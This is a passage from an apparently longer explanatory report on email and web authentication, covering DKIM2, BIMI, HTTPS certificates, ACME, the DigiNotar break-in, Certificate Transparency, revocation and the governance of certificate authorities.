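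DKIM2 is the proposed successor to DKIM, and its designers drew on experience with ARC. The current rules are in Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*. Each organisation that passes a message on normally adds a signature line containing its domain, the time, and the envelope addresses of the sender and the next recipient. The signature also covers all earlier signature lines. A server that changes the message has to add new hashes and a "recipe" for undoing the change.

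Here is what Ben's message to the chess list would carry by the time it reached Ana at mail.example:

| Step | Signed by | Envelope sender | Next recipient | Recorded changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shop.example | ben@shop.example | chess@list.example | None |
| 2 | list.example | bounces@list.example | ana@mail.example | "[Chess]" and footer added |

After verifying both signatures, Ana's mail company makes four comparisons:

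1. The addresses in step 2 match the ones that the list's server has just used in the SMTP exchange.
2. The signer of step 2 matches the recipient in step 1, so shop.example did send the message to the list.
3. When the mail company follows the recipe and removes "[Chess]" and the footer, the result matches the hashes that shop.example signed.
4. The signer of step 1 matches the domain in Ben's From line.

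Under ARC, the mail company would have had to trust the list's statement that Ben's message was genuine, but with DKIM2 it can check Ben's original signature itself.

Naming the recipient also makes replay harder. If the mail service signed a message to spammer@swindle.example, the spammer can't send that copy straight to Ana, because her address doesn't match. The spammer could add a second signature as a forwarder, but this would record swindle.example as the domain that forwarded the message. Any forwarder that sends a message to several addresses must flag it, so large receivers can look for thousands of identical forwarded messages without the flag. The signatures also carry dates, so a receiver can refuse an old one. A contributor to *What do do with ARC*, a thread on the IETF's DMARC mailing list, explained that a malicious forwarder would need a recent message addressed to itself,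 rather than just any message from an archive.

Receivers will still have to judge forwarders. If the chess list adds a link to a scam, the recipe shows who added it, but the mail company has to decide whether to deliver the message. Some companies pay a security service to remove attachments and rewrite links in their incoming mail, which can be impractical to undo. DKIM2 lets such a service state that it has no recipe. The next server then has to trust the service, and it usually does so because the two have a contract.

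DKIM2 also keeps the weakness of relaxed alignment, because a subdomain can sign for its parent domain by default. Clayton and colleagues call it unfortunate that a security control "defaults to authorized", but see no other way to avoid disrupting existing mail. Domain owners can publish a record that forbids subdomains from signing for the parent.

DKIM2 can run alongside DKIM because it uses new header lines that older software ignores, but it helps forwarded mail only if forwarders install it. *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, objects that intermediaries everywhere would need new software and that the recipes raise unresolved data-protection questions. It proposes dividing DKIM2 into two profiles.

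As of November 1, 2026, DKIM2 was still a working-group draft. At an IETF hackathon a year earlier, developers had not got as far as testing their programs against one another. *DKIM2* (2025, updated July 2026), by the vendor CaptainDNS, reports that three programs had since worked together and that the project was about seven months behind schedule. *DKIM2 Explained*, by another vendor, PowerDMARC, reports that no mailbox provider had deployed DKIM2 by August.

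### Did authentication push mail towards Google and Microsoft?

A domain's DNS records also list the server that receives its mail, so Berezin could track who hosts that mail. Among popular domains that receive mail, the share running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. By then Google hosted 21.8% and Microsoft 16.8%, while the next-largest named provider, Proofpoint, hosted 1.9%.

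These figures are approximate. Berezin used a different list of popular domains for the years before 2022, and some domains that appear to run their own server actually use an outside service under their own name. The figures also count domains rather than mailboxes, so they don't measure how many people use Gmail. But the change is too large for these problems to explain it.

Some of the shift happened before DMARC was common. Jukka Ruohonen, who had studied the same question earlier, commented under Berezin's article that self-hosting was already declining about six years ago. In Ruohonen's data from November 2019, Google and Microsoft received mail for about 24% of popular domains. Surveys up to then had found DMARC on fewer than 5% of domains, so it can't have caused much of that early growth. The two companies' share has since risen by roughly two percentage points a year, but that rate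 comes from two measurements with slightly different methods, so it isn't possible to tell whether growth sped up after the 2024 mandates.

Moving to Google also removes only part of the work of authentication, because the shop still has to publish records for its own domain and keep track of everyone who sends mail for it. A person who runs a mail server can meet the same requirements with free software. The extra work may have finally persuaded some to stop running their own servers, but it seems too small to explain why the self-hosted share fell by half.

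Private spam filtering is probably a bigger obstacle. Kamath reported that Google usually marked the family's messages as spam and that Hotmail claimed the server was on a block list. Berezin replied that such a list is almost always Microsoft's own internal one, and that Microsoft sometimes doesn't answer removal requests. Correct SPF, DKIM and DMARC records don't get a server off that kind of list. Kamath's account is anecdotal, but Berezin describes similar trouble for anyone setting up a new mail server in 2026.

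Cost and convenience also draw customers to Google and Microsoft, which sell email together with calendars, document editing and storage. Their customers don't need staff to install security updates or fight spam. A small company might well switch for these reasons even without DMARC. The available data do not separate the causes, but convenience and private filtering look more important than authentication.

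There is better evidence for the opposite effect, that concentration gave the bulk-sender rules their force, because few businesses can do without reaching people who use Gmail, Yahoo or Outlook. Concentration also means that a mistake affects more people. Berezin points out that more than a third of popular domains depend on Google or Microsoft to receive their mail, so a filter change or an outage at either company could affect many of them at once.

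### Paying to show a logo

Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI) gives domain owners a reason to go beyond `p=none`. An owner with an enforced DMARC policy can publish a logo, and participating mail programs display it next to the owner's messages. Gmail and some other services also require a certificate from an approved company that has checked the owner's right to use the logo. The strictest type of certificate requires a registered trademark. Certificates have typically cost around a thousand dollars a year or more, which is much harder for a small club to afford than for a large company.

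The logo is meant to help with lookalike domains, since the owner of sh0p.example would struggle to get a certificate for the real shop's trademark. But it protects only readers who notice when it is missing. Mailbox providers decide whether to show logos and whose certificates to accept.

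## How does a browser check which website it has reached?

When Ana enters airline.example in her browser, the DNS supplies an IP address and the browser connects to the machine there. That machine may not belong to the airline. If Ana is on a café's Wi-Fi, whoever runs it could give her browser a false address, or intercept the connection and answer in the airline's place. HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, guards against both. It encrypts the connection and requires the site to prove its name before the browser requests a page.

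A browser gets a site's public key from the site itself, whereas an email receiver gets a DKIM key directly from the sender's DNS records. The site sends its key in a certificate, which binds the key to the site's domain name and is signed by a third-party organisation called a certificate authority.

### One connection to airline.example

In simplified form, the airline's certificate looks like this:

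```
Name:        airline.example
Public key:  (the site's public key)
Valid:       1 November 2026 to 30 January 2027
Issuer:      Authority X, intermediate 3
Signature:   (made with intermediate 3's private key)
```

The browser may not know intermediate 3, so the site sends a second certificate, in which the authority's main key, called the root, vouches for the intermediate. The two certificates form a chain:

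root key → signs intermediate 3's key → signs airline.example's key

The browser already has the root key because it relies on a root store, a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or the operating system. Apple, Google and Mozilla each keep their own list, and these differ slightly, according to the software magazine Increment. Any authority on the list can vouch for any domain, so one careless authority puts every site at risk.

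Authorities use intermediates to protect the root key. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues more certificates than any other authority, keeps its root key offline and uses intermediate keys for day-to-day signing, according to its builders (Aas, Barnes et al., 2019, *Let's Encrypt*). If someone steals an intermediate key, the authority can replace it without waiting for every browser to update its root store.

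The browser makes three checks:

1. The certificate names the domain that Ana entered, and today falls within its dates.
2. Each signature in the chain is valid, and the chain ends at a root in the root store.
3. The site holds the private key that matches the certificate.

The third check is necessary because certificates are public, so an impostor could copy the airline's. The browser sends a new random number at the start of each connection. The site signs a record of the opening messages, including that number, and the browser verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. The impostor can't produce this signature, and can't reuse one from an earlier visit because it covers a different number.

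If any check fails, the browser shows Ana a warning instead of the page.

### What a valid certificate proves

These checks show that Ana's browser has reached a machine whose operator holds a key for airline.example, and that an authority found that the applicant controlled that name when it issued the certificate. They don't show whether the airline is honest. A swindler can get a valid certificate for a lookalike name such as air1ine.example. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS in 2019.

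Some critics wanted authorities to refuse certificates to such sites. Aas and colleagues object that an authority doesn't see what a site publishes, which can change long before the certificate expires. It could also respond only by cutting off the whole domain, even if the problem were one infected advertisement on a news site. Let's Encrypt used to check Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but stopped for these reasons.

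The certificate doesn't show who runs the server, either. If the airline rents space from a hosting company, that company may obtain the certificate and keep the private key. Ana's browser can't detect this arrangement, just as a mail receiver can't detect that shop.example has hired mailer.example.

The same limits apply when the airline downloads agentco.example's public key over HTTPS to check an agent's signature.

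### Domain, organisation and extended validation

Authorities sell three grades of certificate, which differ in what they check about the applicant.

For domain validation, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. It typically asks the applicant to put a random value somewhere only the domain's holder should be able to edit, such as a file on the website or a DNS record. Some authorities still email the value to an address such as admin@airline.example, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* ban that method from March 2028. The forum is a voluntary body of authorities and browser makers, and authorities must follow its rules because browser makers enforce them.

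The applicant doesn't have a certificate yet, so the authority has to look for the random value over the same unprotected network that certificates are meant to secure. An attacker who diverts the authority's traffic can therefore pose as the airline and get a certificate in its name. Since March 2025, authorities have had to confirm most checks from several places on the internet, so an attacker has to divert traffic in many places at once.

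Organisation validation adds a check of the applicant's legal name and address, for example with a government register or through a site visit. Extended validation requires more thorough checks of the same kind. Both need people to submit and review documents, so they are slower and cost more.

The stricter grades were supposed to tell visitors which company ran a domain, and browsers gave extended validation a special display. But research found that users neither noticed nor understood the difference, and by 2019 Chrome, Firefox and Safari had removed the display or were about to. Browsers also accept any valid certificate for a domain, so an attacker who obtains a domain-validated certificate for airline.example can impersonate the airline even if it pays for extended validation. Helme's (2026) regular scans of the million most popular websites found extended validation on 15,604 sites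 in 2020 and only 4,186 in June 2026.

This failure may not fully apply to agents. Ana doesn't check the company name in a certificate, but the airline's software could read it on every request. Someone would still have to pay for the document checks, and small operators would find that hardest.

### Why most websites went without for twenty years

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect card payments and passwords. In 2015, between 55% and 70% of the pages people loaded still came over unencrypted HTTP.

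Price was one reason. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one name and $766 for one covering all of a domain's subdomains. A company called StartCom gave free certificates to non-commercial sites but charged to revoke them. The charge became a problem in 2014, when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their keys.

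The work also put people off getting certificates. An administrator had to generate a key with obscure commands, paste a request into the authority's website, prove control of the domain, wait, and then install the result. In *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019) report that this often took one to three hours in their informal tests. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on web servers were correctly configured. The administrator had to repeat the job every year or so, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them.

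Many owners also worried that encryption would slow their sites down, although with modern software the slowdown is negligible for most uses. Others saw no need to encrypt a blog or a restaurant menu until news of mass surveillance, and of internet providers inserting advertisements into pages, showed that ordinary browsing was exposed as well.

### How ACME issues a certificate without human help

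In 2012, a group from the University of Michigan and EFF was designing a way to issue certificates automatically, and a group at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was planning a free certificate authority. They joined forces in 2013 and opened Let's Encrypt to the public in December 2015. The new authority was not yet in the root stores, but browsers accepted its certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established authority, had agreed to sign for it. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, says the project could not have launched without IdenTrust's help.

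Let's Encrypt offers only domain validation, because software can do all of it. The site's software and the authority communicate through the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME), which the IETF made a standard in 2019. For airline.example, it works like this:

1. **Account.** The airline's software generates an account key pair and registers the public key with the authority. It signs all its later requests with the private key.
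2. **Order.** It asks for a certificate for airline.example.
3. **Challenge.** The authority replies with a random token. The software combines this with a hash of its account key:

   *response* = token + "." + Hash(account public key)

4. **Proof.** The software puts the response in a file at `http://airline.example/.well-known/acme-challenge/` followed by the token. The authority fetches the file and compares it with the value it expects. Alternatively, the software can publish a hash of the response in a DNS record at `_acme-challenge.airline.example`.
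5. **Request.** The software sends the public key that the website will use, which is separate from the account key.
6. **Certificate.** The authority signs the certificate, and the software downloads and installs it. It repeats the process before the certificate expires.

The hash in step 3 ties the proof to one account. If a swindler orders a certificate for airline.example, the authority will look for a response containing a hash of the swindler's key, and the airline's file won't match.

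Some early challenges were unsafe because many websites share a server. The first version let the authority fetch the file over HTTPS. If a site on a shared server had no HTTPS, one common server program answered with another customer's site, so that customer could have passed the check for a domain they didn't control. The standard now requires plain HTTP for this step.

Let's Encrypt could afford to issue millions of free certificates only if no employee handled them, and automation in turn depended on the certificates being free, so that the software never had to stop for a payment. Let's Encrypt also limited its certificates to 90 days, so short that few people would want to renew them by hand. The rest of the industry is also moving to shorter lifetimes. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, the maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029.

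Many site owners never had to run ACME software themselves. By 2019 about 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, had built Let's Encrypt into their services. About half of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates got them through one plugin for cPanel, a program that hosting companies give customers for managing their sites.

### Pressure from browsers and search engines

Free certificates removed the main obstacles to HTTPS, but website owners who saw no need for it could still go without it. Google gave them a small reason to adopt it by counting HTTPS in its search rankings as "a very lightweight signal" (quoted in Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*). Browser makers also began to reserve some powerful features for HTTPS pages.

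In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started warning people who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page. Until then, browsers had warned about faulty certificates but not about missing ones, so a site whose certificate had expired the day before looked more dangerous than one that had never used encryption. By 2019 Chrome, Firefox and others had begun to mark HTTP sites as insecure, instead of showing a sign on HTTPS sites that users might mistake for a seal of approval.

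### How far HTTPS spread

The best-known measure of HTTPS adoption is the share of Firefox page loads that use it. That share was under 30% in 2014 and 39% at the start of 2016. By December 2025 it was about 80%, according to Willison's *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*. ISRG says it has stayed around that level since roughly five years after Let's Encrypt launched, and that the US share is close to 95%.

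A page load is one visit to one page, so busy sites count for more. Browsing habits also affect the result. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who each search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine results on HTTP sites. One opens every result in a new tab, so one page load in ten is secure. The other returns to Google with the Back button each time, so half of the page loads are secure. The data also come only from users who share them, who made up just 0.7% of people using the standard version of Firefox in 2017.

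The 80% figure is probably too low. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, in *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, explain that the older method undercounts HTTPS because of how it handles errors, redirects and saved pages. The researchers, all at Mozilla, took new measurements from more than 140 million Firefox users in January and early February 2025:

| How the page loaded | Share of page loads |
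|---|---|
| HTTPS from the start | 90.4% |
| HTTP address, but switched to HTTPS | 1.7% |
| HTTP to a local address, such as a home router | 5.5% |
| HTTP | 2.4% |

Excluding local addresses, about 97% of page loads used HTTPS. The share was 96.8% in North America, but 80.5% in Africa and only 51.2% in Sudan.

The number of certificates issued is a poorer guide. Let's Encrypt first issued a million certificates in a day in September 2018 and ten million in a day in September 2025, but most of these are replacements, because a site that uses 90-day certificates needs at least four a year. ISRG's estimates of how many websites it serves range from more than 700 million (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*) to nearly a billion.

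Let's Encrypt's market share depends heavily on what one counts. The figures below come from W3Techs' *Market share trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026), from Helme's scan and from Aas and colleagues:

| What the figure counts | Date | Let's Encrypt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites whose authority W3Techs could identify | January 2026 | 63.8% |
| Certificates on the million most popular sites | June 2026 | 46% |
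| HTTPS sites among the 1,000 most popular | January 2019 | 5% |
| Secure connections by users of Firefox's test version | January 2019 | 3.6% |

The last two rows suggest that Let's Encrypt was not the main direct cause of the early rise in secure page loads. The busiest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere, and some of the rise came before Let's Encrypt opened. It helped the millions of small sites that had never had a certificate much more. Kerschbaumer and colleagues don't try to separate its effect from those of search rankings and browser rules, which arrived in the same years.

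Although certificates are cheap, a few large authorities issue most of them. In Helme's scan, Let's Encrypt and Google together issued 77% of the certificates.

### Why site owners had more to gain than email senders

When a browser warns Ana about airline.example, she may book with a competitor. The airline then loses the sale, and it is also the one that can fix the problem. Forged email, by contrast, often harms people other than the domain's owner.

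The airline also benefits as soon as it installs a certificate, because its visitors' browsers can already check it. A strict DMARC policy works immediately too, but it can block the owner's genuine mail. The main risk with HTTPS is letting the certificate expire, and automation has reduced this risk. In early 2019, 2.2% of popular sites using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all popular HTTPS sites.

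Web certificates also have no equivalent of DMARC's `p=none`. Browsers warn users when a site presents a bad certificate and, increasingly, when it presents no certificate.

A handful of browser makers could introduce those warnings for billions of people through ordinary software updates. Checking agents is harder to organise because websites have to do it. Millions of separately run sites would each have to install the check and decide what to do with agents that fail it, unless they leave both jobs to the few companies that already filter their traffic.

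## What went wrong with web certificates, and what fixed it?

Any authority in a browser's root store can issue a certificate for airline.example, and Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency*, puts their number at several hundred. An attacker can therefore impersonate a well-defended site by breaking into a poorly defended authority.

In 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, to issue fraudulent certificates, and the victims were Google users. DigiNotar earned less than €100,000 from website certificates in the first half of that year, according to *DigiNotar reports security incident*, a press release from its parent company, VASCO.

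### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government, published its findings in *Black Tulip* (2012).

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011, moved on to the office computers, and on July 1 reached the part of the network that held the eight certificate-issuing servers. These had no direct internet connection, so the intruder relayed commands through the machines already under control. The signing keys were in a separate hardware device that staff unlocked with smartcards, but some keys were evidently left unlocked so the servers could sign routine lists automatically. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10.

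On July 19 DigiNotar repaired a routine test, which then flagged certificates that didn't match the company's records. Over the next eight days staff found and revoked several batches. The company hired a security firm but did not disclose the break-in, and by the end of July it believed the problem was over.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate for `*.google.com`, which covers Gmail and Google's other services. In August somebody used it against people in Iran. The attacker probably planted false addresses in DNS servers, so that people who typed Google's address reached the attacker's machine. Their browsers checked the certificate, found DigiNotar's valid signature, and showed no warning. The attacker could then read their traffic and collect their passwords. Fox-IT identified 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the other addresses it sampled belonged to relays that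 people use to hide their location. The number of victims is uncertain, since many people can share an address and one person can use several.

The attack came to light on August 28, when a user wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome wouldn't open Gmail. Chrome had an extra check for Google's certificates, and the attacker's certificate failed it. If the attacker had chosen a site whose owner didn't also make a browser, the certificate might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

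Fox-IT found 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had full control of the servers that kept the records and had deleted or altered some of the records, so nobody could say which DigiNotar certificates were genuine. On September 3 the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

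Removing even this small authority was disruptive. Laurie reports that for a time the Dutch could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or buy electricity on the international market, because the systems for doing so relied on DigiNotar certificates.

The intruder left a signature on one server, and the same signature had appeared after a break-in that March at Comodo, a much larger authority. Several other traces pointed to someone in Iran.

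### A public record of every certificate

Chrome's extra check had worked, so engineers considered letting every site tell browsers which keys or authorities to accept. But Laurie, who worked on the problem at Google, explains that if the airline announces a key and then loses it, browsers will refuse to open the site until the announcement expires. A short expiry time avoids this but gives little protection.

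The airline can instead publish a DNS record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for its domain. Honest authorities check this record, but an intruder who controls an authority's servers can skip the check. Only 53,130 of the 819,002 sites that responded to Helme's June 2026 scan published such a record.

Google's engineers chose to leave the authorities' power alone and make its use visible. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the first specification of the system, describe public logs to which anyone can add certificates and from which nobody can remove them. In the form that browsers now use, it works like this:

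1. **Submission.** Before issuing a certificate for airline.example, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs. Browsers will not accept this version, but signing a false one counts as a violation just as issuing the final certificate would.
2. **Promise.** Each log replies with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
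3. **Issuance.** The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate.
4. **Check.** Ana's browser rejects the certificate unless it carries timestamps from at least two logs that the browser trusts.
5. **Monitoring.** Programs called monitors download all new entries and look for particular names. If the airline's monitor finds a certificate the airline didn't order, the airline can demand its revocation and report the authority.

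The logs sign promises because certificate authorities refused to make their customers wait for a finished entry. A log keeps copies in several places, and bringing them into agreement can take hours or even days after a fault.

To keep a log from changing old entries, its software arranges them in a hash tree. With four entries, and "+" meaning that two values are joined end to end, the calculation is roughly:

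```
a = Hash(entry 1)     b = Hash(entry 2)
c = Hash(entry 3)     d = Hash(entry 4)

g = Hash(a + b)       h = Hash(c + d)

root = Hash(g + h)
```

The log signs the root, which depends on every entry. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log supplies only *d* and *g*. The person checking hashes entry 3 to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, and combines *g* with *h*. If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log.

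A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n*. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is smaller than a kilobyte.

A similar calculation shows that the log has only grown. Suppose it held entries 1 and 2 yesterday, so its root was *g*. Today it supplies *h*, and anyone who kept *g* can combine it with *h* and compare the result with today's root. They will match only if the first two entries are unchanged.

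Nearly all public certificates now go through this process. Helme's scan recorded about 658,000 certificates and found timestamps on 657,853 sites.

### When the log itself is dishonest

However, a dishonest log could sign a timestamp and never add the certificate, or show one tree to browsers and another to monitors. Ana's browser could ask for proof that the airline's certificate is in the log, but the request would reveal which site she was visiting. Major browsers don't request this proof, mainly to avoid revealing that information but also to avoid delays.

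Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used automated proof software to work out who can still escape blame. The test was strict: after a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence must identify every party responsible and nobody innocent. The analysis compared the basic system with two extensions:

| System | Who must be honest for the evidence to expose a guilty authority? |
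|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | The monitor and the logs |
| Browsers also send monitors the signed roots they have seen | The monitor and the logs |
| Browsers also send a monitor the certificates and timestamps they have received | The monitor |

Sharing roots can expose a log that shows different trees to different people. But the monitor still doesn't have the hidden certificate, so it can't check whether an authority did anything wrong. If the browser sends the certificate, the monitor has the authority's signature as evidence.

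Chrome does a limited version of this. It sends Google a random sample of the certificates that participating users encounter. If it samples each one with probability *p*, and *n* participating users receive a false certificate, the chance that Google gets at least one copy is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose Chrome samples one certificate in 10,000. An attack on 30,000 participating users would then have about a 95% chance of exposure, but an attack on a single journalist would have a 0.01% chance. The method suits mass surveillance like that in Iran much better than targeted spying. It also gives Google part of the users' browsing history, and it works only if Google's monitor acts on what it receives.

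For everyone else, the guarantee depends on the logs. Treitz found that each major browser with a published policy trusts only seven or eight log operators, and an attacker would need two of them and a certificate authority to cooperate.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Logs also help only if somebody reads them. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 that Cloudflare had not requested. Cloudflare runs a service at that address, which millions of devices use to look up domain names. An impostor who had one of these certificates and controlled the network could have answered those lookups and sent people to false sites.

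Fina entered all twelve certificates in the public logs. They looked suspicious because one named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the other domain names on them didn't exist. But Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after somebody posted about them on Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff mishandled two reports sent through the company's own channel for security problems, and began to investigate after seeing a message on a public mailing list. On September 3, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a Mozilla mailing list that three of the certificates were still valid.

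Cloudflare runs a log and offers its customers a monitor. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it failed to use the monitor properly itself. The system sent no alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because of the noise, it had left alerts off for some of its domains.

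Fina said that it had made the certificates for internal tests, entered the wrong address, and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no sign of misuse. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina, but Microsoft's did. Cloudflare considers the discovery lucky because most programs that look up domain names don't require certificates to be in a log, so the certificates would have worked in those programs even if Fina had not logged them.

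If a company that runs its own log and monitor can miss twelve false certificates in eighteen months, a small business is unlikely to do better without help. The system works for small businesses mainly when outsiders check the logs for suspicious entries on their behalf.

### Why revocation did not work

After finding a false certificate, the authority still has to stop browsers from accepting it. It can publish a list of revoked certificates, or let browsers check one certificate at a time through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

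Browsers in Iran checked with DigiNotar's server whether the false Google certificate had been revoked. DigiNotar had overlooked the certificate, so the server did not report it as revoked. On September 1, 2011, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to treat every certificate missing from its records as revoked.

A correct answer from the authority might not have helped, because browsers commonly opened the page if no answer arrived. Authorities' servers were sometimes slow or unavailable, so requiring an answer would have cut people off from legitimate sites. Laurie sums up Google's experience of consulting an outside server while a page loads as "it will fail and it will be slow." But an attacker who can redirect Ana to a false airline can usually also block her browser's question to the authority, so her browser would get no answer and open the page.

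The authority also learned from the question which site she was visiting. Fox-IT could count the affected IP addresses in Iran because DigiNotar's server had recorded the source address of each query about the Google certificate. Any authority could collect similar records about visitors to its customers' sites.

Websites can avoid the privacy problem by fetching a recent signed answer themselves and sending it with the certificate. Helme found 210,377 sites doing this. But an impostor can leave the answer out, and browsers normally continue without it. The CA/Browser Forum has since made OCSP optional.

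Software makers can also block a certificate through their own updates. In the 1.1.1.1 case, about nine hours after Cloudflare reported the certificates, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking them. Fina took about eighteen hours to revoke them all.

### Letting certificates expire sooner

A short lifetime limits the damage from a bad certificate even if no browser learns of its revocation. The industry has lowered the maximum in stages:

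| Maximum lifetime | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|
| 825 days | A CA/Browser Forum vote in 2017 |
| 398 days | Apple's decision after a failed Forum vote in 2019 |
| 200 days | Forum rule, in force since March 15, 2026 |
| 100 days | Forum rule, from 2027 |
| 47 days | Forum rule, from 2029 |

Browser makers pushed for these cuts, but many authorities resisted because their customers would have to renew more often. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, describe the 2019 vote as one of the most contentious in the Forum's history. All seven browser makers that took part supported limiting certificates to about thirteen months, but only 35% of the voting authorities did. Apple announced it would enforce the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google soon followed.

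Most site owners will hardly notice the next reductions in certificate lifetimes. In Helme's scan, 77% of certificates already lasted 90 days, and software that renews them automatically can do so more often. The owners with work to do mostly hold the 15% of certificates that last more than 200 days. Let's Encrypt now also issues certificates that last six days.

Expiry is still slow to stop an attack. A 47-day certificate issued on July 10, 2011, would have stayed valid until August 26, two days before the Gmail user's post, so the attack in Iran could have gone ahead almost unchanged.

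### Why company names did not protect people

Logs and short lifetimes deal with certificates issued to the wrong party, but they don't stop a swindler who gets a certificate for a lookalike domain such as air1ine.example. The airline can use a monitor to look for names that resemble its own. Grindal and colleagues add that somebody who takes over the airline's real domain by fraud will also pass the authority's check.

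Extended validation was supposed to help visitors tell the real airline's site from the fake one, because browsers displayed the verified company name in the address bar. In a field experiment published in 2019, Thompson and colleagues removed that display for some Chrome users, and most measures of their behaviour did not change. For the display to help, a visitor to the fake site would have had to know that the real airline's site normally showed a name, notice that it was missing, and leave.

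*OpenID for European Digital Identity* (Termont and Esteves, 2026) reports that the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, concluded that such displays were "adding cost and complexity but little or no benefit." A company name can also mislead, because a swindler might legally register a business under the airline's name in another country, and the authority would then truthfully confirm the name.

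### How browser makers discipline authorities

Each browser maker decides which certificate authorities to keep in its own root store, and the CA/Browser Forum can't remove one. An authority dropped from the main root stores loses most of its business.

Symantec was a much harder case than DigiNotar because its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones in 2015, so rejecting them at once would have blocked people from a large part of the web. In September 2015, Google discovered that a Symantec-owned authority had issued a certificate for google.com during a test. Google later alleged that Symantec had improperly issued more than 30,000 certificates, while Symantec admitted to 127. In July 2017, nearly two years after the first discovery, Google announced its plan to withdraw trust. Chrome then phased out the certificates over several releases.

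Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting certificates that the certificate authority Entrust issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its record of meeting security standards. Limiting the penalty to new certificates gave site owners time to switch. Cloudflare reports that Entrust arranged to keep serving its customers through another authority, SSL.com.

Google's rules for Chrome's root store also require authorities to phase out public web certificates that can identify the machine opening a connection as well as the site receiving it. This requirement was written with browsers in mind, and they don't need certificates that identify the connecting machine, but some companies' servers rely on them to recognise each other. Agents could have used them too. For example, agentco.example might have identified itself to the airline with the same kind of certificate the airline shows to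 Ana. Operators that want to do this will need certificates from outside Chrome's system.

Grindal and colleagues defend private control of the web certificate system. They argue that browser makers understand the technology and want people to feel safe online. Governments, they argue, have authority only over their own territory and may be attackers. Kazakhstan's government, for example, made people install a root certificate that it could use to read their encrypted traffic.

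A 2018 study found errors in more than 12% of certificates issued in 2012 but in only 0.02% of those from 2017. This is good evidence that certificate authorities became more careful about the rules. It is weaker evidence about break-ins, because a false certificate can be well formed. Fox-IT warned that some of DigiNotar's false certificates might have been almost indistinguishable from genuine ones.

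### Who gave them the job?

Nobody elected the browser makers to set rules for certificates, and website owners and users have no votes in the CA/Browser Forum. Grindal and colleagues, who counted 55 certificate authorities and 11 browser makers in the Forum in 2023, see the authorities as representing website owners and the browser makers as representing users. But the Forum's 2019 vote did not bind Apple, and website owners had to renew their certificates more often whether or not they agreed.

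Grindal and colleagues also say that browser makers don't compete with certificate authorities, so they gain nothing by excluding one unfairly. That no longer holds for Google, which now runs its own authority while making rules for its competitors and deciding whether they have broken them. In Helme's scan, 203,436 sites used certificates from Google Trust Services, more than from any other authority except Let's Encrypt. Symantec and Entrust both faced serious complaints, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Google acted to win their customers.

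Other countries have reason to worry about depending on American companies for certificates. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) examined about 232,000 popular domains and found that US authorities had issued 75.9% of the certificates in the European Union and 77.8% of those in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western sanctions led certificate authorities to revoke many Russian sites' certificates. The Russian government set up its own authority, but Chrome and Firefox don't trust it, so Russians have to use other browsers to visit the affected sites.

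A European site can buy a certificate from a European authority, but that authority still needs the approval of American browser makers. The EU has tried to change this by law. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation, on electronic identification, created a type of certificate that names the legal entity behind a website. Audited companies on official EU lists issue these certificates. At first, websites could choose whether to use them. Article 45 of the revised regulation, adopted in 2024, requires browsers to recognise them and display the names.

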